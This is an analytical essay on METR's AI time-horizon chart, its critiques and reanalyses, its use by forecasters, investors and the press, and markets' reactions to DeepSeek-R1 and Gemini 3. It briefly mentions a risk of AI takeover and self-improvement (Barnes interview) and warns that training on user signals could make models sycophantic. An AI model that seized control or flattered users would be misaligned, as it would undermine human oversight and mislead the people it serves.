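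If every timing is too long by the same factor, the whole chart shifts but the doubling time stays the same. Replies to the criticism that the timings are slow usually rely on this point. One reader who agreed with much of Witkin's critique answered that the chart's straight line is the interesting part. Witkin argues that the factor probably grows with task length, because an expert can save much more time on a long task than on a one-minute task.

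If the one-minute timings are right, but experts would finish the 16-hour tasks in a tenth of the recorded time and the overstatement grows smoothly between those lengths, the range from 1 to 960 minutes shrinks to 1 to 96. That is about two thirds as long on a logarithmic scale, so a doubling time of four months would become six months. Many forecasts would change, but growth would still be exponential and fast.

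Witkin also says METR should have given more prominence to its results on "messy" tasks, which resemble real work more closely. METR rated its tasks of a minute or longer on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a single mistake can ruin the result. No model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. This is a fair warning about models in early 2025, but it doesn't show that messiness caused the failures. That would require comparing messy tasks with tidy ones of the same length. METR later found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass SWE-bench's tests, which is clearer evidence that automatic scoring overstates how useful the work is.

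### What the reanalyses changed

METR calculates its confidence intervals as if every human timing were exact. Witkin predicted that intervals for the timings themselves would be "enormous". In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in the human times when estimating the horizons. The models' confidence intervals became only 14% wider, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

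Systematic errors had a larger effect. If all the timings were wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since giving up after three hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

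These results support Kwa's view that the trend is much more certain than any single horizon. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best engineers, a possible bias that remains untested. If it did, the long tasks would take a typical engineer longer than the recorded times suggest, and the true doubling time would be shorter. This bias would counteract the error Witkin suspects. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check for it.

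Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the assumption that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for a model by the same amount. They used item-response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability together. They fitted it to 26 models and the 228 tasks, and let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve.

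The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range that take people longer are hardly more difficult for a model. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flat part matters most for models of GPT-4's generation, which have horizons of two to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

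Their method also predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than the standard method did, on all 12 measures they tried. But when they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time, the points were almost identical to METR's after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore represent general ability at software tasks well even where "minutes of human work" is the wrong unit. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They assume that the tasks are representative and the human timings are meaningful, so their work doesn't answer Witkin.

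The past trend predicts future horizons less reliably than it appears to. Moss found that four reasonable growth curves fit METR's data equally well but give very different predictions for later models. Nguyen and Fithian add that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks longer than those in the suite. Horizons could jump without much change in ability if difficulty levels off again as tasks get longer, while a steep rise in difficulty could make real progress look like a slowdown.

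Other critics think METR's method makes models look worse than they are. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people fail long tasks too, and compares each model with the human success rate at each task length. It defines the horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Part of that speed comes from the definition, because as a model's success curve approaches the human curve, the point where they cross moves rapidly towards infinity, even if the model improves steadily. The human curve is also probably too low, given METR's explanation of why its engineers failed.

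### Training toward a handful of tasks

In the original suite, only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, and the leading models' horizons were in that range for much of 2025. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. The paper that introduced HCAST describes what its tasks involve, and critics have argued that a lab could easily produce or buy similar ones for training and so raise its models' horizons.

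A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon substantially. In a logistic fit like METR's, the expected number of successes must match the actual number. Fourteen tasks over two doublings of length make seven per doubling, so each additional task a model completes raises its horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%, if the slope of the curve stays the same. Seven additional tasks would double it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours.

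Some models had also probably seen answers to some of the tasks, a problem known as contamination, though nobody has shown how much this raised their time horizons. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR used and found that 11 of these had public solutions and another 10 had public task descriptions.

There is no evidence that any lab trained specifically for METR's chart. Such training is also unlikely to explain a six-year trend across models from several companies, including early models released before the task suite existed. The stronger concern is that labs may train for this kind of task for good commercial reasons. Any task that a program can score can also be used for reinforcement learning. Kwa concedes that a scorable test would have to be more realistic than the labs' own training tasks to avoid overestimating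 real-world performance, and that such a test is hard to make. A longer time horizon can therefore reflect a real gain in skill that is larger on scorable work than on other work.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new version of the measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

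The leading models' time horizons have reached about a human working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among these models and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the original paper's seven-month doubling time. The doubling time of about four months that both articles attribute to the original chart comes from later models.

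The acceleration was already visible in January, when Kwa estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, doubling every three and a half months. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated their long-run trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. A model with a horizon of one 40-hour week is only about two doublings short of that. If the new rate continued, models would reach it in the spring of 2027, roughly seven months after GPT-6 Astra's release. However, the human times for the new long tasks are estimates, and if an estimate is double the true time, a model that solves the task looks twice as able as it is.

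METR also tested models on work that needs judgment. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another test, the models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims of rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, Newsroom America reports. Two kinds of task are too few to measure how far judgment lags behind coding, and METR's staff have demanding standards for evaluations because designing them is their job. Still, these results are what one would expect if labs improve models fastest on work that a program can score.

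A day later Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own research work. At 80% success, Naam's extrapolated METR horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolated horizons come from converting models' scores on other benchmarks into METR's units, not from METR's own measurements, and they use the 80% level, where METR's curve is least reliable. Even so, errors in the conversion would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold gap, and METR's own findings about messy tasks and unfamiliar code also suggest that its horizons overstate what models can do in real work.

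## How the time-horizon chart reached forecasters, investors and the press

The time horizon reached the public on 19 March 2025 through METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a post for general readers. METR stated that it measured the horizon at a 50% success rate, put the pace at one to four doublings a year, and warned of "substantial model error". It also explained why large measurement errors need not ruin a forecast. A tenfold error in the horizon equals 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), which shifts a forecast date by about two years at seven months per doubling.

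METR was less careful when it described the future. In its summary, it predicted agents that could do many software tasks that now take people days or weeks. Further down, it predicted that "generalist" agents would perform "a wide range of week-long tasks" if the trend lasted another two to four years, and month-long projects by the end of the decade if it continued. It mentioned neither programming nor the 50% success rate in those later predictions.

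The summary's timeframe also varied. METR's newsletter said "in under five years", but West (2025, *METR*) posted the same summary on a forum that day with "in under a decade". Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or about four years and four months at the original pace. Five years therefore roughly matches the trend, while a decade leaves room for a slowdown.

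In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the technical paper but accused METR of dropping its "careful qualifications and nuance" in the blog post and tweets. The criticism is fair for the post's closing forecasts but too sweeping for the post as a whole, which keeps several of the qualifications. When they wrote, the chart had already reached the Financial Times, and people on social media were predicting that within 12 months AI would handle most messy mental tasks longer than an hour.

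Marcus and Davis also objected to the sample tasks along the chart's vertical axis, such as finding a fact on the web, which the chart places at 11 minutes. How long that takes a person depends on the fact. METR had timed particular tasks in its suite, but anyone who saw only the chart could easily think the label applied to web research in general.

### AI 2027 and the shape of the curve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published two weeks after METR's post, is a detailed scenario of the next few years. In it, AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence, an ability far beyond any human's, during 2027. The argument for that date rests partly on the time horizon. The forecasters assumed that METR's trend would keep speeding up, so that by 2027 AI could complete software tasks that take people years. AI could then do the labs' programming, which would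 speed up further research.

A respectable argument supports the assumption of a speed-up. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa accepts that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is coming, growth must at some point become faster than exponential, though the argument doesn't establish when or by how much.

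A small change in this assumption moves the dates a long way. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months

A one-hour horizon must double about 11 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. The table starts from one hour in March 2025 and assumes that the first doubling takes four months. The values of r are illustrative, not the forecasters' own settings.

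| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Months to a working year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 74 | May 2031 |
| The same | 44 | November 2028 |
| 10% shorter | 27 | June 2027 |
| 15% shorter | 22 | January 2027 |

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The first four doublings take 14 months in that case, compared with 16 at a constant pace and 19 if each takes 10% longer than the one before. Differences of that size can easily fall within METR's error bars, so several years of data may fit all three curves.

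The reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found the same problem in the real measurements. Its 95% interval for when the horizon reaches 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 under steady exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 under one of the accelerating curves. The AI Futures Project, which the *AI 2027* forecasters run, later built a model with a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. According to Kwa, changing that parameter alone can move the forecast date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

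The scenario's title did not convey this uncertainty, and many people had presumably read it as a plain prediction. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A distribution with a long right tail can easily peak years before its median.

### From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5

People also used the time horizon to check the *AI 2027* scenario. In August 2025, forum user tdo (2025) posted METR's results for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Another user replied that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* required four hours at 80% by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest horizon when the year ended, reached 27 minutes at 80%, about a ninth of the required time.

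Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the chart in a similar way. Greenblatt had thought very fast progress was possible in 2025, perhaps with an eight-hour horizon by August. The horizon's actual doubling time that year was about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Progress was therefore about 50% faster than the long-run rate, but far short of the fastest scenario.

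In their own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's final year would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside AI's own contribution to research, they expected it to come even later because computing power and staff would grow more slowly.

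Opinion shifted in December 2025, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. In the July 2026 podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October but said two months later that he had never felt so far behind. METR published its time-horizon estimate of almost five hours on 19 December. It's hard to say how much of the shift the estimate caused, since Karpathy and thousands of other programmers had been trying the new tools for themselves.

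On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Cotra used the chart to predict the longest horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year, starting from Opus 4.5's five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median to 24 in case the recent acceleration was real, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In March, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that the January forecasts for software already looked much too conservative, and quoted the new estimate with its very wide error bars.

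Others drew conclusions that the data couldn't support. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for using the chart to compare American with Chinese models, and open models with closed ones, when so few tasks fall in the relevant range.

### Sequoia's century of work

In January 2026 investors got a version with almost no qualifications. The essay *2026*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, tells founders that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as "the ability to figure things out", has arrived. It uses METR's seven-month doubling time to project that agents will "work reliably" on day-long expert tasks by 2028, year-long ones by 2034 and century-long ones by 2037.

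Sequoia starts from about 30 minutes of reliable work. The time until agents can do a task of length T is then D × log₂(T / 30 minutes), where D is the doubling time. The table counts from January 2026 and assumes an eight-hour day and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Length of task | Sequoia's date | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 2028 | May 2028 | May 2027 |
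| A year | 2034 | January 2033 | January 2030 |
| A century | 2037 | November 2036 | March 2032 |

Sequoia's arithmetic is roughly right, though its date for a year's work is about a year too late. The date fits better if a year means all 8,760 hours rather than only working hours. With the more recent doubling time of about four months, the date for a century's work moves almost five years earlier.

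Neither doubling time justifies the word "reliably", because each describes only how fast the horizon grows at a fixed success rate. If that rate is 50%, a model in 2037 will fail half of its century-long tasks. Sequoia may have had 80% in mind, since its 30 minutes is close to Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, but the model would still fail one such task in five. If those 80% horizons are ten times too long, as Moss calculates, every date will be 23 months later at the slower pace or 13 months later at the faster one.

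Nobody has the data to measure time horizons at 99% success, a rate nearer to what an employer would call reliable. Kwa estimates that measuring them would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. METR's first post used "reliably" for a stricter standard than 50% success. It said the best models could reliably complete only tasks of up to a few minutes, when their 50% horizon was about an hour.

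Sequoia acknowledged that agents still fail and sometimes "charge confidently down exactly the wrong path", but it left out the 50% success rate, the error bars and the restriction to technical tasks. Its main example is an agent that finds a job candidate in 31 minutes, which is not the kind of work METR tested. The draft reviewers included Noam Brown of OpenAI and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, so people who knew the field had a chance to object.

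The essay is good evidence that a prominent investor used the chart to advise startups on what to build, but it doesn't name an investment that Sequoia made because of the chart.

### METR's corrections and MIT Technology Review

METR staff were already trying to correct such readings. Kwa published his list of limitations on 22 January. On 6 February METR opened *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page that now answers common questions. It explains that a time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can act on its own, that a two-hour horizon doesn't cover everything a person can do in two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

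The page also illustrates 50% success with GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help with only some of its failures.

That February, an MIT Technology Review article about the misreadings called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. In March, Thompson (2026) quoted her remark in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* and proposed a companion to Goodhart's law, under which a measure that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision".

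Thompson's article of 17 March gave METR's February estimate for Anthropic's latest model, which was more than 14 hours. METR had corrected a mistake in its code on 3 March, and Cotra's figure two days later was about 12 hours. The correction probably explains the difference, but the error bars are so wide that the two figures are practically the same.

METR encouraged alarm as well as restraint. In *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded before the chart came out, Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that "the scientist in me" wanted to add caveats to the numbers. Barnes also said that people should be very alarmed, because AI might be able to improve itself within two years and even a 1% risk of an AI takeover would matter. Anyone with that view has a reason to want the chart to spread, even if some of its caveats get lost.

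### The New York Times and Odd Lots

The New York Times covered the chart for general readers in April 2026, in an article that The Star republished in full as *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The article explains that METR tests only programming and AI research, and that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace. It also quotes Witkin's criticism of the method and describes a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

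But the article never mentions the 50% success rate or the error bars. It describes the horizon as the length of task that an agent could complete "reliably", the same word Sequoia had used. It also introduces the measurement with the question of how long agents "could work before getting stuck", which is the first misreading that METR tries to correct on its page.

In Odd Lots' *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg podcast episode from the same month, two METR staff members spent almost an hour discussing how the measurement works and what it means. The episode's written description says Claude Opus 4.6 completed work that would take a person almost 12 hours, but omits the success rate and the type of task. People who saw only the description in a podcast app read a claim that METR would not have made.

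### Labs' rivalry and the stock market

According to the Times, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores". The article gives no example of this, such as a lab training a model for METR's tasks or changing a release date because of its score. The major AI companies do give METR free computing credits in return for help testing their models, so they evidently take its work seriously.

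The chart is also poorly suited to launch-day competition between labs, because METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model. Its result for Opus 4.5 came out weeks after the release. METR also skips some models. In May 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon.

Labs certainly compete on coding. As Wiblin points out, coding skill is easy to train by reinforcement learning, sells well and helps labs automate their own research. This competition would lengthen time horizons even if nobody at a lab looked at the chart. Companies also had more direct motives than the chart for spending hundreds of billions of dollars, which the Times says they did "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory". According to Wiblin, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May, and demand for chips was growing faster than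 supply.

The article says it "may be only a slight exaggeration" to say that the chart is holding up the global stock market. The reporter attributes the idea to unnamed others, hedges it twice and gives no share prices. Odd Lots likewise mentions the rising chart alongside rising share prices but doesn't claim that one drives the other. Testing the idea would require comparing share prices just before and after METR publishes a result, ideally on days without other AI news. Sequoia's essay and the Bloomberg episode support the more modest claim that people in finance know the chart and talk about it.

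### When models outgrew the tasks

In February, METR (2026) reported that even its enlarged task suite was nearly saturated. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* describes a wave of alarmed posts about the result. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. Marcus called this a red herring, because the model had run out of tasks only at a 50% success rate and would have plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. Wildeford was right that METR could no longer say how long the horizon was, but as Marcus argued, that doesn't mean the model could do such tasks dependably. Marcus also warned against extending the curve forever, which he compared to assuming that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will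 keep doubling until college.

When METR published its longer tasks in November, Kinniment and colleagues mentioned both the restriction to AI research and the growing difficulty of measurement in their title. Press accounts kept the contrast between work that can be checked and work that requires judgment. Faisal put this contrast in the headline and also reported that most of the human completion times were estimates. Newsroom America added that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Neither account gave the success rate on which the new horizon was based, so a reader could take "a week's worth of human work" to mean work that the model normally finishes.

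By this time the chart was no longer the main influence on the *AI 2027* forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted on 10 November that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check this estimate far less easily than the chart.

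Lifland and colleagues' dates still depend on the method. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These extrapolations extend measures such as staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, not the time horizon. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate for Anthropic, an acceleration that even Kokotajlo's version had given a less than 4% chance. Naam argues that the original scenario had already diverged from practice, because its horizons were more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google report for their own work.

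### Public opinion and the chart's defenders

No survey appears to have tested whether the time horizon, or any other headline capability metric, changed what the public thinks about AI. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, told the Times that METR's evaluations had been "hugely influential" and had reached audiences well beyond Silicon Valley. This is an informed impression of their reach, and it doesn't show whether they changed what people believed. The evidence for changed expectations comes from forecasters such as Cotra and Greenblatt, who published their reasoning and follow AI far more closely than most people.

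Supporters of the chart think it informed its audience well. Cotra, who works at METR, calls it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, and according to the introduction to Barnes's interview, many regard the work as the most useful AI forecasting in years. Wiblin admits that in past episodes he overstated what the chart implies about AI taking over AI research. He still presents it as important evidence, but he repeats the warnings about tidy technical tasks, unfamiliar code and the 50% success rate, and adds that coding is only part of AI research. His example suggests that a popular account can easily include the main qualifications.

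The chart was also a better guide to AI progress than the public mood in 2025. Wiblin recalls that many people considered GPT-5 a flop, but on METR's measure it raised the record for OpenAI's models from o3's 92 minutes to 137 in under four months. That is a doubling about every six months, slightly faster than the original trend.

METR's forecasts have so far been too slow, at least for the kind of software work it measures. In March 2025 it expected AI to be able to do week-long tasks in another two to four years, but the leading models' 50% horizon reached about a working week after 20 months. A working week is also about the 80th percentile of the range Cotra gave in January 2026 for the end of that year.

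## DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 and the response of markets and rival labs

Forecasters such as Cotra explained how the time-horizon chart changed their predictions, but investors seldom explain their trades. The evidence about investors is therefore mostly share prices, which many factors affect at once. Two releases from 2025 are the usual examples of published results affecting share prices or company plans. A week after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model, the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company before it. Two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive sent staff an emergency memo.

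### DeepSeek's scores and its training cost

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025 as a reasoning model with downloadable weights. The company claimed that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, which had 30 problems, DeepSeek reported 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1, a difference of about a fifth of one problem. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it reported 97.3% for R1 and 96.4% for o1. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5%.

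R1 was far cheaper to use than o1-preview. Developers paid $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1-preview, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). The more famous number was a training cost of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek had published the month before R1's release in its report on V3, the model it built R1 from. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

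That figure left out earlier research and trial runs, salaries, and the cost of buying the chips. It also left out the extra training that turned V3 into R1, but this omission was small. DeepSeek later estimated that the computing for reinforcement learning, the main part of that training, cost about $294,000.

Taboga compares the $5.576 million with Stanford University's estimates of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Those estimates also cover only the computing for training, so the comparison is roughly fair, though GPT-4 was almost two years older and training had become cheaper. Most of DeepSeek's cost figures are self-reported, and later analyses raised doubts about them. Even if the $5.576 million is right, it covers one successful training run, so it doesn't show that a new company could catch up with OpenAI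 for $6 million.

### Why Nvidia fell

On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its value by about $590 billion, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). By then R1's scores had been public for a week and the cost figure for a month. DeepSeek's app had just overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. The timing suggests that investors reacted after the news had spread widely and outside analysts had discussed it, rather than when DeepSeek published its results.

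Looking at which companies lost value helps to separate the market's reaction to the scores from its reaction to the cost. A strong score from a new competitor is bad news mainly for companies that sell rival models, while a claim that its model needs little computing is bad news for companies that sell chips. In January 2025 chipmakers lost the most, while Meta, which develops its own models, gained.

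A later Chinese release offers a rough comparison. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, also scored close to the best models, but Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens and made no claim of unusually cheap training. These are Taboga's figures for the change in share prices around the two releases:

| | DeepSeek-R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
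| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese lab) | no listed shares | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese lab) | no listed shares | −17.1% |

Nvidia's stock fell nearly four times as much after R1, which came with a cost claim, as it did after K3. Taboga concludes that investors read R1 as news about how much computing AI needs, and K3 as news that one more company could supply a leading model at the going price.

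That reading is plausible, but two episodes can't establish it. Both happened during an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip shares and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Zhipu and MiniMax weren't listed in January 2025, so nobody knows whether R1 would have hurt their shares too.

The scores still mattered in January 2025, because a cheap training run is alarming only if the resulting model is good. Benchmark parity with o1 made $5.576 million comparable with what American labs spent. It seems likely that the scores made the cost figure a credible threat and that the cost figure determined which shares fell.

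Nvidia's value has since recovered. Its 17% fall, a loss of $590 billion, implies that it had been worth about $3.5 trillion, and *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) puts its value in March 2026 at $4.49 trillion. Its revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Cheaper models seem to have increased demand for computing. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, weekly use grew from about half a trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Investors who sold on 27 January had assumed that cheaper answers would mean fewer chips, and had not allowed for how many more answers people would ask for.

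R1 doesn't explain why OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, though it may have affected the model's price or the final preparations. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and said then that it planned to release the model around the end of January. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) nevertheless describes the release as a response to R1. It also reports that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days.

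### Gemini 3 and the "code red" memo

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. It took first place on LMArena with 1501 points, the first score above 1500 (Invezz, 2025). It displaced xAI's Grok 4.1, which had reached 1483 a day earlier. An 18-point lead means voters would prefer Gemini 3 in about 52.6% of direct comparisons. Gemini 3 also beat ChatGPT on several other tests, according to Google's own results and outside leaderboards.

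Alphabet's shares rose more than 10% in the week after Gemini 3's release. Berkshire Hathaway had disclosed a large stake in Alphabet four days before the release, and at the end of that week a news outlet reported that Meta might buy Google's AI chips. Either piece of news could have raised the price regardless of the model's leaderboard results.

On 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT without saying exactly which fixes should come first. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*, he wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable and more personalized, and to answer a wider range of questions. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT,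 Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) adds image generation to the list. Teams were to hold daily calls and lend one another staff. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

These second-hand lists describe qualities of the product and don't show whether Altman also set a target on a public ranking. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* contains a hint of a connection, citing the Wall Street Journal's report that Altman wanted "better use of user signals". In practice that means training models more on how users react to answers, which could well raise OpenAI's rank on LMArena even if nobody was aiming for that. Futurism warns that such training could also make the models more sycophantic.

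The memo promised a new reasoning model for the following week that would beat Gemini 3, according to The Daily Upside's *Behind Sam Altman's 'Code Red' Response to OpenAI Competitors' Gains*. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. Ten days is too short to develop a large model, so the memo can only have affected the final adjustments or the release date. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for releasing the model that week. OpenAI released a new image model on 16 December, and Goldman (2025) described the release in Fortune as part of a race with Google's image generator, Nano Banana. Image generation was on the memo's list, but OpenAI had presumably been working on that model for months.

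OpenAI also had a reason for alarm unrelated to Gemini 3's scores. Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, before Gemini 3 came out, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*. Google had declared its own "code red" three years earlier, as Goldman (2025) recalled the day after the memo. ChatGPT's success in attracting users, rather than its rank on a leaderboard, had prompted that declaration.

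The memo is good evidence that competition changed OpenAI's plans, since the company put off products that would have earned money. It is weaker evidence that scores drove the change, because a disappointing comparison with rivals' products would explain the decision about as well. The same is true of the upheaval at Meta after Llama 4.

### What an event study can and cannot show

Economists try to get past single cases with event studies, which compare prices just before and just after many similar events. The usual first step is to subtract the return that one would have expected anyway:

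abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly it normally moves with the market. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the market, the market's 1.5% fall explains about 3 points of Nvidia's 17% fall, and the remaining 14 or so are abnormal. Taboga's percentages do not include this adjustment.

Nvidia's fall was big enough to stand out from ordinary price movements, but most effects are not. If a share typically moves 2% a day for unrelated reasons, it typically moves about 2% × √5, or 4.5%, over five days for those same reasons. To detect an average effect of 1% with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need a standard error of 0.5%, which requires about 80 independent releases. Combining many shares into a portfolio reduces the noise and the number of releases needed.

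In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) classed a company as exposed to AI if its shares tended to rise in weeks when use of AI models on OpenRouter grew. Around releases by the leading labs, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for standard influences such as company size and recent performance reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. Other labs' releases had smaller effects.

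The exposed shares also did better in weeks without major releases. Borri and colleagues found an average lead of 0.60% a week over the whole period and 0.34% with the release weeks left out. Investors therefore seem to learn something from releases, but more than half of the lead built up at other times.

A release delivers scores, prices, a demonstration and a usable product on the same day, so an event study can't separate investors' reactions to each. One partial test is whether models with higher scores move markets more. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) examines long-term government bond yields, which should rise if investors expect AI to bring much faster growth, around 47 releases from late 2022 to August 2025. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around releases of models with downloadable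 weights. Neither a model's LMArena score nor its distance from the best model at the time made a meaningful difference.

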